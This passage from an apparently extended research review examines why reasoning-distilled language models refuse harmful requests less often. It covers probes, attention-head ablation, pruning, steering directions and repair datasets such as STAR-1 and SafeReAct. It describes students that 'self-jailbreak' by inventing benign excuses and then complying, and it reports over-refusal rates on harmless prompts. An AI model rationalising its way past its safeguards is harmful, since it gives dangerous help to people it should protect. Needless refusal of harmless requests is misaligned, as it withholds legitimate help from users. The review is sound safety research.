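| Ordinary ethics questions answered correctly | 59.14% | 25.72% | 53.31% | 52.49% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest safety regressions on three of the four measures, and reinforcement learning caused the largest on stereotyping. DeepSeek's distilled models stayed closest to the chat models on toxicity.

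The training groups in the table are less distinct than their labels imply. The s1.1 models were trained on R1's traces, so the "supervised" and "distillation" groups both learned from DeepSeek's reasoning models and differ mainly in the amount and kind of data and in their starting models. The reinforcement learning group includes DeepScaleR, which started from DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, and two 4B models from Qwen3, a family whose small models learned partly from larger ones. The table therefore can't show what reinforcement learning does without a teacher model. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied more models, 26 in all, grouped by training strategy, but they too compared finished models rather than training matched ones.

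Privacy was the one area where DeepSeek's students improved throughout. The prompts contained personal details of five people and asked for those of one.

| Private details disclosed | Chat models | s1.1 | DeepSeek's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example exchanges | 86.30% | 96.65% | 81.47% |
| After three examples of refusing | 22.36% | 82.72% | 5.12% |
| After three examples of disclosing | 96.53% | 88.17% | 49.70% |

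DeepSeek's students declined these requests more often than the chat models did. They also declined far more ethics questions, although some of those responses may not have been real refusals. The students refuse more in some situations and less in others. This looks more like a change in what triggers a refusal than the loss of a general ability to refuse, which should have made refusals rarer everywhere. The s1.1 models did much worse on privacy, so learning from traces doesn't always produce this gain.

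### Training that stays closer to the starting model

If harmless training weakens refusals by changing a model too much, methods that limit the change should help. The simplest is a lower learning rate. Protecting the first five tokens of the response worked well for Llama, but it doesn't apply directly to reasoning distillation, because the developer wants to change how responses begin. A developer could protect the first tokens after the thinking section, but the reasoning may already have determined whether the model refuses.

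Low-rank updates such as LoRA limit movement in another way. The addition that they train to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, low-rank distillation with an addition of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But training fewer numbers doesn't guarantee a small effect on refusals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one fixed vector to a chat model's internal state was enough to make it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If one direction can change refusals that much, a rank-16 update could disturb them too. Low-rank distillation should still be worth trying, ideally alongside full fine-tuning of the same chat model on the same traces, with both students trained until they are equally good at mathematics.

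In on-policy distillation, which Qwen used in the second step of training Qwen3-8B, a teacher scores the student's own responses, so the student trains on text it would already produce. *SafeSteer* uses this method to strengthen refusals in chat models, with 100 harmful prompts and a loss restricted to 50 tokens associated with refusing. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average harmful compliance over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while the model's average score on five general tests went from 68.90% to 69.17%. Refusals can therefore change a good deal without harming mathematics, even if the two share neurons. Reasoning distillation needs a large improvement in mathematics with little change to refusals, which *SafeSteer* did not test. A natural next experiment would be to train on ordinary traces while penalising any change in those 50 tokens' probabilities on harmful requests.

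## Are refusals still inside the student?

A student that answers a harmful request may still have most of what it needs to refuse. Students almost always recognise harm when asked about it, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests, most of DeepSeek's students responded safely to nearly every plain request when they had to answer without thinking. According to the suppression hypothesis, the internal basis of refusal survives reasoning training but no longer controls the answer. Three research groups have looked for that basis inside students, and all three made students refuse more with small interventions. Their results make it unlikely that training completely overwrote the basis of refusal. They are weaker evidence that a refusal mechanism survived intact, because most of the interventions could also have produced refusals in other ways.

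### What suppression and overwriting predict

A toy model shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Let $h$ be how harmful a request looks to the model internally, $w$ the strength of the link from perceived harm to refusal, and $c$ the pull towards complying. The chance of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(wh - c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Overwriting weakens the link, so $w$ falls. Suppression leaves $w$ alone but raises $c$, or lowers $h$ while the model is thinking.

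In the invented cases below, $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The chat model has $w = 8$ and $c = 4$. Suppression raises $c$ to 9 in one student, and overwriting lowers $w$ to 3 in the other. An intervention then lowers $c$ by 5 in both students.

| Invented case | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Harmful, after intervention | Harmless, after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
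| Chat model | 98% | 2% | | |
| Suppressed student | 27% | under 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Overwritten student | 27% | 2% | 98% | 73% |

The intervention brings refusals of harmful requests back to 98% in both students, so a test with only harmful requests can't distinguish them. They differ on harmless requests, most of which the overwritten student now refuses too. Raising $h$ instead of lowering $c$ tests the link more directly, because raising $h$ has no effect if $w$ is zero.

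Prompts and probes can also help separate the two hypotheses. If refusals are suppressed, a short safety reminder should restore many of them without making the student refuse everything. If they are overwritten, a reminder should help little or make the student refuse indiscriminately. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal state. A probe could detect harm under either hypothesis, so only a probe for refusal itself can help separate them.

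### Safety prompts

Li and colleagues tried three safety prompts on DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students without changing any weights. ICD shows the model an example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. PAT adds text that an optimiser has tuned to encourage refusals. Self-Remind adds a reminder to behave responsibly.

| Student and prompt | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Correct on GSM8K |
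|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no safety prompt | 33% | 29% | 88% |
| 8B, ICD | 17% | 1% | 77% |
| 8B, PAT | 19% | 21% | 81% |
| 8B, Self-Remind | 27% | 13% | 75% |
| 7B, no safety prompt | 45% | 29% | 92% |
| 7B, ICD | 23% | 1% | 81% |
| 7B, PAT | 29% | 11% | 87% |
| 7B, Self-Remind | 34% | 17% | 83% |

Li and colleagues conclude that post-training did not remove the students' safety mechanisms. The prompts clearly work, although Self-Remind's gains on JailbreakBench are small enough that they could be chance, since the benchmark has only 100 requests. But ICD gives the student a refusal to imitate, and language models are good at continuing a pattern. Prompts can also produce refusals in models that never had safety training, as the description of a polite assistant did in Pythia 12B. These results therefore show that the students can refuse when prompted, but not that an earlier safety mechanism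 survived.

The prompts also lowered the students' arithmetic scores by 5 to 13 points. Li and colleagues take this as a clue that reasoning and safety exclude each other, so that activating one masks the other. The pattern across prompts doesn't fit this explanation well. In the 8B student, Self-Remind lowered the arithmetic score the most (13 points) and reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench the least (6 points), while PAT lowered arithmetic by 7 points and reduced harmful answers by 14. An irrelevant instruction can distract a model from a word problem, which would lower its score without any competition between reasoning and safety.

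### Pruning the weights used for reasoning

If reasoning masks refusals, removing the parts of the student that it uses for reasoning should bring refusals back. Li and colleagues looked for these parts with the Wanda score, which estimates how much each connection matters for a given kind of text:

$$S = |W| \cdot \lVert X \rVert_2$$

Here $|W|$ is the size of a weight and $\lVert X \rVert_2$ is the overall strength of the signal that reaches it while the model processes the text. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of strength 2 scores 1. A weight of 0.1 that receives a signal of strength 30 scores 3, so a small weight can matter more than a large one. (Li and colleagues write of pruning "neurons", but the formula scores individual weights.)

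A high score on reasoning text isn't enough to make a weight specific to reasoning, because many weights matter for every kind of text. Li and colleagues therefore used a set difference:

1. Score the weights on reasoning traces from s1K and take the top 40%.
2. Score them again on safety data built from AdvBench, and take the top 30%.
3. Prune the weights that are in the reasoning set but not in the safety set.

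This removes 10% to 40% of the weights, depending on how much the two sets overlap. If the rankings were unrelated, it would remove 28%. For comparison, Li and colleagues also pruned 20% at random.

Targeted pruning clearly lowered both students' harmful-compliance rates on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, while random pruning hardly changed them. Li and colleagues say targeted pruning fully restored safe behaviour.

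However, some of the improvement could come from fitting the method to the tests, because Li and colleagues used the test sets to develop it. They used AdvBench data to decide which weights to spare, and chose the two cut-offs, 40% and 30%, by how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench.

Pruning may also have damaged the students' ability to comply. A useful answer to a harmful request is often a long, organised explanation, like the traces in s1K. A student that can no longer write one will look safe to a judge that only checks for harmful content. Random pruning is a weak control, because most randomly chosen weights matter less than those in the top 40%. A better control would remove weights equally important for an unrelated skill, such as translation.

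A possibility between these two is that the pruned student still writes well but no longer reasons at length. Pruning would then have much the same effect as an empty thinking section. That would support the view that the reasoning process stops refusals from appearing, but it wouldn't identify a separate reasoning mechanism that suppresses them.

Li and colleagues partly answer the worry about damage from pruning. Their repair method trains a student's internal states on harmful requests to match those of the pruned model. The repaired students lost no more than 2 points in mathematics and still declined few harmless prompts. If pruning had badly damaged the model's internal states, they would probably have made a poor training target. However, the pruned model also received a written safety reminder when it produced those states, so pruning may not fully explain the result.

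### A refusal signal that drops at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked refusals through the chain of thought. Their probe takes the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}$ at one token and returns a refusal score:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Yin and colleagues fitted the probe's $\mathbf{W}$ and $b$ on 256 examples, using the last layer's state at the end of the thinking section. Half the examples were AdvBench requests that the model had refused, and half were ordinary requests that it had answered. The probe was over 95% accurate on examples it hadn't seen. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking section.

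In DeepSeek's students and other models with poor safety results, the score rose as the model thought and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its thinking section. Yin and colleagues call this the "refusal cliff". Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, had little or no drop. Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

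The closing tokens are almost identical in every output, so a low score there must depend on information from earlier in the text. Attention heads carry that information. Each layer of a model has a set of them, and each head copies selected information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the heads responsible for the drop, Yin and colleagues isolated what each one added to the internal state at that point, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, and scored it with the same probe:

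$$s = \mathbf{W}^{\top}\Delta\mathbf{h} + b$$

Most heads had little effect on the score, but a few, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly reduced it. Yin and colleagues named these "refusal suppression heads".

They tested these heads by setting their outputs to zero and rescaling to keep the overall signal stable. Switching off about 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. Switching off about 3% brought harmful compliance below 10%, compared with 31–32% on JailbreakBench for the unmodified 7B and 8B students.

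This is better evidence than the probe scores alone, because Yin and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the probe and then found a change in what the models wrote. But it has the same weakness as the pruning test. Yin and colleagues treated every output that wasn't harmful as a refusal and did not analyse ambiguous or fake refusals. They also avoided switching off 10% of heads when generating text because the output might collapse. Switching off 3% could already cause some damage, which would count as an improvement in safety. They acknowledge that one head can serve several purposes and that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head. Switching off the same number of random heads, and checking the answers to harmless questions, would show how much of the improvement comes from real refusals.

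### Harmfulness or an intention to refuse

Yin and colleagues interpret the probe's high score during thinking as an intention to refuse. But in their training data, the refused requests were all harmful and the answered ones were all harmless, so the probe could reach 95% accuracy by detecting harm alone. In that case, a high score would only mean that the student still represents the request as harmful while it works out how to help.

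In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the chat models they studied had one direction in their internal state for harmfulness and another for refusal. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who tested OpenThinker.) A direction is a pattern of activity that researchers can measure or add to. At the last token of the user's instruction, internal states grouped by how harmful the instruction was, while at the end of the whole prompt they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

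In a second experiment, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked the models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. The correct reply was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", so the models could move towards refusing without judging the instruction harmful. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal in safety-trained models.

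Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal judgement of harm. A model can therefore keep a strong harm signal after training has removed most of its refusals, so finding that signal in a student is weak evidence that the student's refusals survived.

A fairer probe would separate requests the model refuses from those it answers, whether or not they are harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* trained both harm and refusal probes on two Qwen2.5 chat models, before and after fine-tuning them on 10,000 reasoning traces. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The harm probe was still 98% accurate after fine-tuning. The refusal probe, which had worked in the middle or later layers, became no better than always guessing the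 more common outcome. The paper describes this as a failure to decide correctly whether to refuse, rather than a failure to recognize harm.

That looks like overwriting, but the fine-tuned models had probably not lost refusals altogether, because they still avoided a harmful answer to about 75–80% of the harmful requests. The decision to refuse may instead have come to depend on the chain of thought, which would make it hard to predict before the model starts writing. The result is also limited to these two models, which lost safety without losing reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B and small Gemma and Ministral models did not show this pattern.

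Yan and colleagues similarly compared harmful requests that Qwen3-4B had refused with ones it had fulfilled. With thinking off, the two groups could be told apart in the later layers, particularly within the empty thinking section. With thinking on, they overlapped throughout the chain of thought, although harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart. This counts against reading Yin and colleagues' high scores as an intention to refuse. It isn't decisive, because Yan and colleagues studied a different model and averaged over many tokens, which could have hidden a real difference.

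In their results, the separation between refused and fulfilled requests weakened after reasoning training, but certain attention heads that support refusals by attending to the empty thinking section kept doing so. A student could easily have lost part of its basis for refusal and kept the rest.

The timing of decisions is another reason to doubt that the refusal score measures what the student is going to do. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in DeepSeek's 8B student, the first sentence of the chain often settled the outcome, at least on prompts where different chains led to different outcomes. If the score stays high until the last few tokens even in chains that were heading for compliance from the start, it can't be tracking that decision. Both findings would be easier to explain if the score measured recognition of harm.

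The evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence for the high scores before it. Yin and colleagues trained the probe at the end of the thinking section, so its scores are most reliable there, and switching off heads that lowered the score also reduced harmful answers. If the probe detects harm, the drop would mean that information about harm doesn't reach the point where the answer begins. That would still be a form of suppression, because the student would have the information it needs to refuse but not use it.

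Yamaguchi and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that students have an internal basis for the refusals they still make. They compared prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, and extracted a refusal direction from the difference. Interfering with this direction changed how often all four models complied, including both DeepSeek students. The effect was less reliable than in chat models, and the models' scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30%, so refusals in reasoning models seem more entangled with other abilities. The experiment doesn't show whether the same basis is active, but outweighed, when a student complies.

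### Compliance and perceived harm in s1.1-7B

Yong and Bach compared the student s1.1-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it started from, along two directions they extracted from the chat model.

For the compliance direction, they gave the chat model safety-related questions from XSTest with system prompts that told it either to help with everything or to refuse everything. They kept the responses that followed the instruction and took the difference between the average internal states of the two groups. For the perceived-harm direction, they asked the model to classify the questions as safe or unsafe, with system prompts that pushed it towards one answer or the other. The score of an internal state $h_l$ at layer $l$ is its projection onto the direction $v_l$:

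$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $V$ joins the directions from all layers, so that scores from different layers are comparable.

At the end of a harmful request, before any thinking, the chat model had a strongly negative compliance score and s1.1-7B had a strongly positive one. The gap appeared mainly in the later layers. Yong and Bach conclude that reasoning training made the model more compliant in general. In the toy model, that is a rise in $c$. But at this point the chat model is about to write a refusal, while the student is about to start a chain of thought. Some of the gap could reflect this difference in format, because the direction used for the score comes from the text of refusals and helpful answers.

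Next, they measured the effect of self-jailbreaking sentences. Whenever s1.1-7B wrote one, they regenerated it until the judge no longer flagged it, keeping the preceding text the same. The averages below come from 102 cases.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

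All six kinds of excuse lowered perceived harm and raised compliance. Assuming that the user had benign intentions lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance the most, by 4.4. So the excuses change the model's internal state.

The absolute level of perceived harm is much less certain than these changes. Before thinking, both the student and the chat model appeared to represent StrongREJECT requests as safe when Yong and Bach built the direction from response tokens, but as clearly unsafe when they built it from prompt tokens. Perceived harm fell similarly at self-jailbreaking sentences with either direction, so that finding doesn't depend on which tokens they used.

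Finally, Yong and Bach tried to reverse the effect by adding the perceived-harm direction to the model's internal state just after a self-jailbreaking sentence. About 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request without this addition, and refusals became more common as they increased its strength. In one case, they set the strength at each layer to counteract the perceived-harm score there, and the student refused a request about promoting hate instead of making excuses for it.

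Adding refusal directions to a model can create refusals as well as recover them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that doing so generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted, with the largest effect in Llama models. If Yong and Bach had only pushed s1.1-7B towards refusing, the result would be weak evidence of what had survived distillation.

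Raising perceived harm is more informative because it acts one step earlier. The student still has to turn a stronger impression of harm into a refusal, which it couldn't do if training had destroyed the link between them. A push along the perceived-harm direction could also affect refusal directly, but probably not by much, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so a push along one moves the model only a tenth as far along the other. The directions also had different effects when Yong and Bach asked the model for help classifying a harmful request. Making the model less compliant led it to decline the task, while lowering perceived harm led it to call the request safe.

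This is the best evidence for suppression in any student, and it suggests that s1.1-7B kept at least part of the link between perceiving harm and refusing. But it covers only one student and only cases with self-jailbreaking, so it doesn't explain the many harmful answers that come without an excuse. Testing the same intervention on harmless requests would show whether it makes the model refuse those too.

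### Where the "original" refusals came from

Li and colleagues write that reasoning masks the model's "original safety mechanisms". However, they ran their prompt and pruning tests on DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, and Yin and colleagues' main results also come from the same two models. Both students began as pretrained models, so any refusals inside them must have come from pretraining or distillation.

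If the refusals came from pretraining, it is still fair to say they were suppressed, because they existed before distillation and training on the reasoning traces could have masked them.

If the student's refusals came from stock refusals without a chain of thought in DeepSeek's general examples, they would still return when someone blocked or shortened its reasoning, as the suppression hypothesis predicts. But the student would fail to refuse after thinking because it had never learned to, not because reasoning training had suppressed its refusals.

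Li and colleagues' repair method also worked on OpenThinker-7B, which did begin as a safety-trained chat model. Its harmful-compliance rate on JailbreakBench fell from 43% to 0%. This result can't show that the earlier safety training survived in OpenThinker, because the method worked about equally well on DeepSeek's students and so doesn't depend on a model having had such training.

Running the same tests on the starting models would help identify where the students' hidden refusals come from. If pretrained Llama-3.1-8B refuses as often and as selectively as the 8B student when given the same safety prompts, pretraining is enough to explain the student's hidden refusals. If it refuses much less, the student probably learned them from DeepSeek's examples. For students that began as chat models, researchers could check whether the restored refusals cover the same requests that the chat model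 refused, including harmless ones it refused by mistake. A close match would be strong evidence that the original refusal mechanism had survived.

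## What it takes to restore refusals

A student needs little training to start refusing again. A thousand safety traces made DeepSeek's students safer than chat models of the same size, and adding just 50 to the training data for s1.1-7B kept it refusing more than 95% of harmful requests. Repair takes so few traces that it is practical for almost any developer. The small number is weaker evidence about why refusals disappeared, because a student may also learn to refuse quickly from scratch.

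### Tens of thousands of safety traces

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, a set of about 40,000 examples, from harmful and harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. R1 wrote five responses to each prompt. If a safety classifier accepted all five, the researchers kept the prompt and one response picked at random.

This rule favours easy prompts. If R1 answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the rule keeps that prompt with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77% when $\alpha$ is 0.95 but only 3% when it is 0.5. It therefore removes most of the hard prompts, where a student most needs examples. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to Qwen3-8B's own responses and trained the model on those that passed. The model's combined error rate, which averages harmful answers on three tests with over-refusals on a fourth, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%.

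*RealSafe-R1* used 15,000 examples. Its 8B model had a harmfulness score of 0.00 on plain StrongREJECT requests, against 0.19 for the same student trained on SafeChain. It also scored higher on AIME 2024 (50.57% against 40.48%) and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems (91.73% against 90.07%). But the RealSafe models refused substantially more of XSTest's safe prompts than DeepSeek's original students did, as well as more of the unsafe ones.

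### One thousand traces

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, put their effort into selection:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the instructions into eight risk categories, each with a written policy on how to respond.
3. R1 received each instruction together with the relevant policy, and wrote a chain of thought that applied the policy before answering.
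4. GPT-4o scored every trace from 0 to 10 for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 traces scored 10 on all three.
5. The researchers thinned out the most common sources and categories until 1,000 traces remained.

They then fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models on the resulting dataset. Training made five passes through the data with 128 examples per step, for a total of about 40 steps, whereas DeepSeek's original training took at least 25,000. The table compares STAR-1 with SafeChain in the two smallest distilled models. Safety is the average share of safe responses over four tests, and reasoning is average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

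| Training | 1.5B safety | 1.5B reasoning | 7B safety | 7B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 35.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 random SafeChain examples | 66.1% | 41.3% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 71.3% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1 (1,000 examples) | 90.3% | 43.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5 chat model | 81.6% | 16.1% | 80.7% | 44.9% |

The first 1,000 SafeChain examples accounted for about 85% of the improvement, and the other 39,000 added only 5.2 and 3.5 points. The content of the traces evidently matters more than their number. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 of their own traces with middling scores, safety reached only 76.0% and 83.9%. The policies probably matter too, since R1's ordinary safe responses also made poor training data until researchers told R1 to refuse immediately.

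The share of safe responses rose from 56–68% to 95–96% in the three larger students. Reasoning scores fell by 1 to 3 points in four of the five students and rose by 1.3 points in the 32B student.

Over-refusal is STAR-1's main weakness. Two of the repaired students complied with only 68.9% of harmless XSTest prompts on average. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless lookalikes of the harmful requests and had R1 answer them. Adding these examples raised the average to 78.1%, while safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

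A safety trace also has to match the student's response format. When Wang and colleagues removed the chains of thought from STAR-1 and trained on only the answers, the 1.5B student reached 54.1% instead of 90.3%, although the 8B student still reached 89.5%. Chat models, however, became slightly safer when trained on the answers alone.

### Fifty traces mixed in from the start

Yong and Bach drew 50 safety traces at random from STAR-1 and added them to the thousand or so traces used to train s1.1-7B. They retrained the student from its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the safety traces, and accuracy on MATH-500 and a set of hard science questions did not fall. Both safety tests contain only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the student also refused more harmless ones.

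This experiment prevented the loss of refusals rather than restoring them. The chat model already refused harmful requests, and its reasoning training included the safety traces throughout, so it may never have stopped refusing. STAR-1's own experiments are a harder test because the students finished their reasoning training before being trained on any of the safety traces.

The 50 traces also lowered the student's compliance score, measured along the same internal direction as before, so when the student still made excuses, they led to a harmful answer less often.

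### Choosing examples by the refusal signal

Yin and colleagues used their refusal probe to choose training examples. For each one, they took the refusal score at its plateau during the student's thinking, $I$, and the score at the end of the thinking section, $I'$. The difference

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

is large when the signal is strong during the thinking and then collapses. From about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, they kept the 700 with the largest drop, or 1.7%.

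| Training set | Harmful answers (JailbreakBench), 8B | 7B | Accuracy (MMLU-Pro), 8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| 700 chosen by the drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The 700 examples clearly work, and they reduce accuracy less than the full set does. It is less clear that the probe's selection is the reason. Yin and colleagues compared their selection with larger filtered sets but not with 700 randomly chosen examples, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, a random 1,000 did almost as well as the whole of SafeChain. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge as well as reasoning, so it could miss damage to long chains of mathematical reasoning.

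### Training internal states instead of answers

Li and colleagues wrote no safety traces at all. Their method, SafeReAct, changes the student's internal states with a loss in two parts. The first part covers harmful requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i} \left\lVert M^{(i)}(x_{\text{harm}}) - M_{\text{safe}}^{(i)}(x_{\text{harm}} + s) \right\rVert$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the internal state of the student at layer $i$, $M_{\text{safe}}$ is a copy without the weights that matter most for reasoning, and $s$ is a one-sentence safety reminder that only the copy receives. The second part keeps the student close to its original self, $M_0$, on reasoning problems:

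$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{i} \left\lVert M^{(i)}(x_{\text{reason}}) - M_0^{(i)}(x_{\text{reason}}) \right\rVert$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Training therefore starts entirely on safety and ends with both parts weighted equally. It takes 300 steps and changes only a low-rank addition to the model's weights. Li and colleagues compared this method with SafeChain on four student models.

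| Student | Harmful answers (JailbreakBench): before | SafeChain | SafeReAct | Correct on GSM8K: before | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 45% | 8% | 1% | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 33% | 27% | 0% | 88% | 63% | 87% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 23% | 7% | 0% | 94% | 81% | 94% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 9% | 0% | 93% | 79% | 91% |

In the models that Li and colleagues checked, refusal phrases appeared in 2–3% of answers to XSTest's harmless prompts before the repair and 3–4% after it. The method also cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model, but that model's score on medical questions fell by 3 points.

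SafeReAct's training data contains no refusals to imitate, so the students must already have been able to write them. This supports the view that they have an unused ability to refuse, though the safety reminder may explain some of the effect.

### A student's own safety traces

Lee and colleagues used that ability. They told each student that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its chain of thought and answer, and discarded whatever a safety classifier rejected. Then they trained the student on its remaining traces with the instruction removed, along with its ordinary responses to harmless prompts to preserve its other behaviour.

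The reason to expect less damage is that a student's own writing rarely surprises it. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of them that the classifier accepts, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any other source $r$ of accepted responses,

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The first term is the unavoidable price of ruling out unsafe responses. On a harmless prompt where $\alpha$ is 0.99, it is only 0.01. The second term is zero if the responses come from the student itself and positive if they come from a model that writes differently. (On harmful prompts, the instruction to refuse changes how the student writes, so the second term isn't exactly zero even there.)

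For Qwen3-1.7B, its own traces had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. These correspond to average losses per token of about 0.4 and 2.0, so training on STAR-1's traces changes the weights more.

| Model | Harmful answers (StrongREJECT): before | STAR-1 | Own traces | Reasoning: before | STAR-1 | Own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 82.1% | 77.0% | 74.1% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 57.3% |
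| DeepSeek 7B | 63.6% | 47.9% | 41.9% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 54.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Training the three DeepSeek students on their own traces preserved or improved their reasoning, and they refused at most 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. With STAR-1, the 8B student's over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 12.0%. But training the 8B student on its own traces removed only half of its harmful answers, and the 1.5B student hardly improved.

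Training a model on another model's traces can fix more errors than training it on its own, but it can also do more damage to its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student on traces from Qwen3-1.7B, its combined error rate fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when they used its own traces, but its reasoning got worse. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the DeepSeek student's traces. The two models are about the same size, so the damage can't simply come from a small student failing to follow a large teacher.

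### Is there a safety tax?

Huang and colleagues coined the term "safety tax" in 2025 for the claim that restoring a reasoning model's safety reduces its reasoning ability. One of their training sets pairs harmful requests with a short fixed thought and a refusal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training on 1,000 such examples cut the 8B student's harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 0.6%. The student also lost 4.7 points of reasoning accuracy and refused half of XSTest's harmless prompts. In Li and colleagues' table, SafeChain appears to reduce arithmetic performance even more.

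By contrast, SafeReAct lowered mathematics scores by at most 2 points, STAR-1 slightly improved the 32B student, and DeepSeek's 1.5B student gained 3.5 points from training on its own traces. Some of the apparent gains probably don't reflect better reasoning. All six repair methods that Lee and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B raised its average by 2 to 3 points, even though some of the methods have almost nothing in common. Perhaps any further training made the model's final answers easier to grade.

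The results for SafeChain suggest that the loss in reasoning accuracy from safety training depends on how developers train. Li and colleagues found that training on SafeChain lowered GSM8K accuracy by 21 points for the 7B student and 25 for the 8B student, while Lee and colleagues found drops of 0.6 and 1.7 points for the same students and dataset. Both groups trained low-rank adapters, but Li and colleagues added them throughout the network, while Lee and colleagues added them to only two parts of each attention layer. Changing weights across more of the network may explain the larger losses, although other settings also differed.

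Some safety training recipes therefore do reduce mathematical ability, but this loss doesn't seem inherent to refusing. Safety training can cause it in much the same way that training on mathematics weakens refusals, and the remedies are similar: smaller changes to the weights, training text close to what the student would write anyway, and some examples of the ability the developer wants to keep.

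### What a small dose proves

Yin and colleagues expect a student that still has an internal intention to refuse to need only a few good examples. Their reasoning suggests that a behaviour which returns after 50 examples was there all along, but its return does not prove this.

But refusing plainly harmful requests is also easy to learn. Students already classify nearly all such requests as harmful when asked, so they only need to learn to connect that classification to a refusal, and refusals are short and similar. A thousand traces taught s1.1 a new way of responding, which is arguably harder. Suppose a small dose of training had a 95% chance of restoring refusals if they were suppressed and an 80% chance if they were overwritten (invented figures). Its success would then raise the odds of suppression over overwriting by a factor of only about 1.2.

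Real data from Wang and colleagues support the same point. The five students they repaired began as pretrained models without safety training, and all reached at least 90% safe responses after about 40 steps. A small dose evidently works even when there is no earlier safety training to reactivate, though it could still have built on refusals from pretraining or from DeepSeek's general examples.

Training on the same safety data can produce very different results. On StrongREJECT, both Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek's original 7B student gave about 36% safe responses. After training on the thousand examples in STAR-1, it gave 99.0% in Wang and colleagues' study and 52.1% in Lee and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, while Lee and colleagues trained only a low-rank addition, so the examples probably changed the student much more in Wang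 and colleagues' study.

### A control for reactivation

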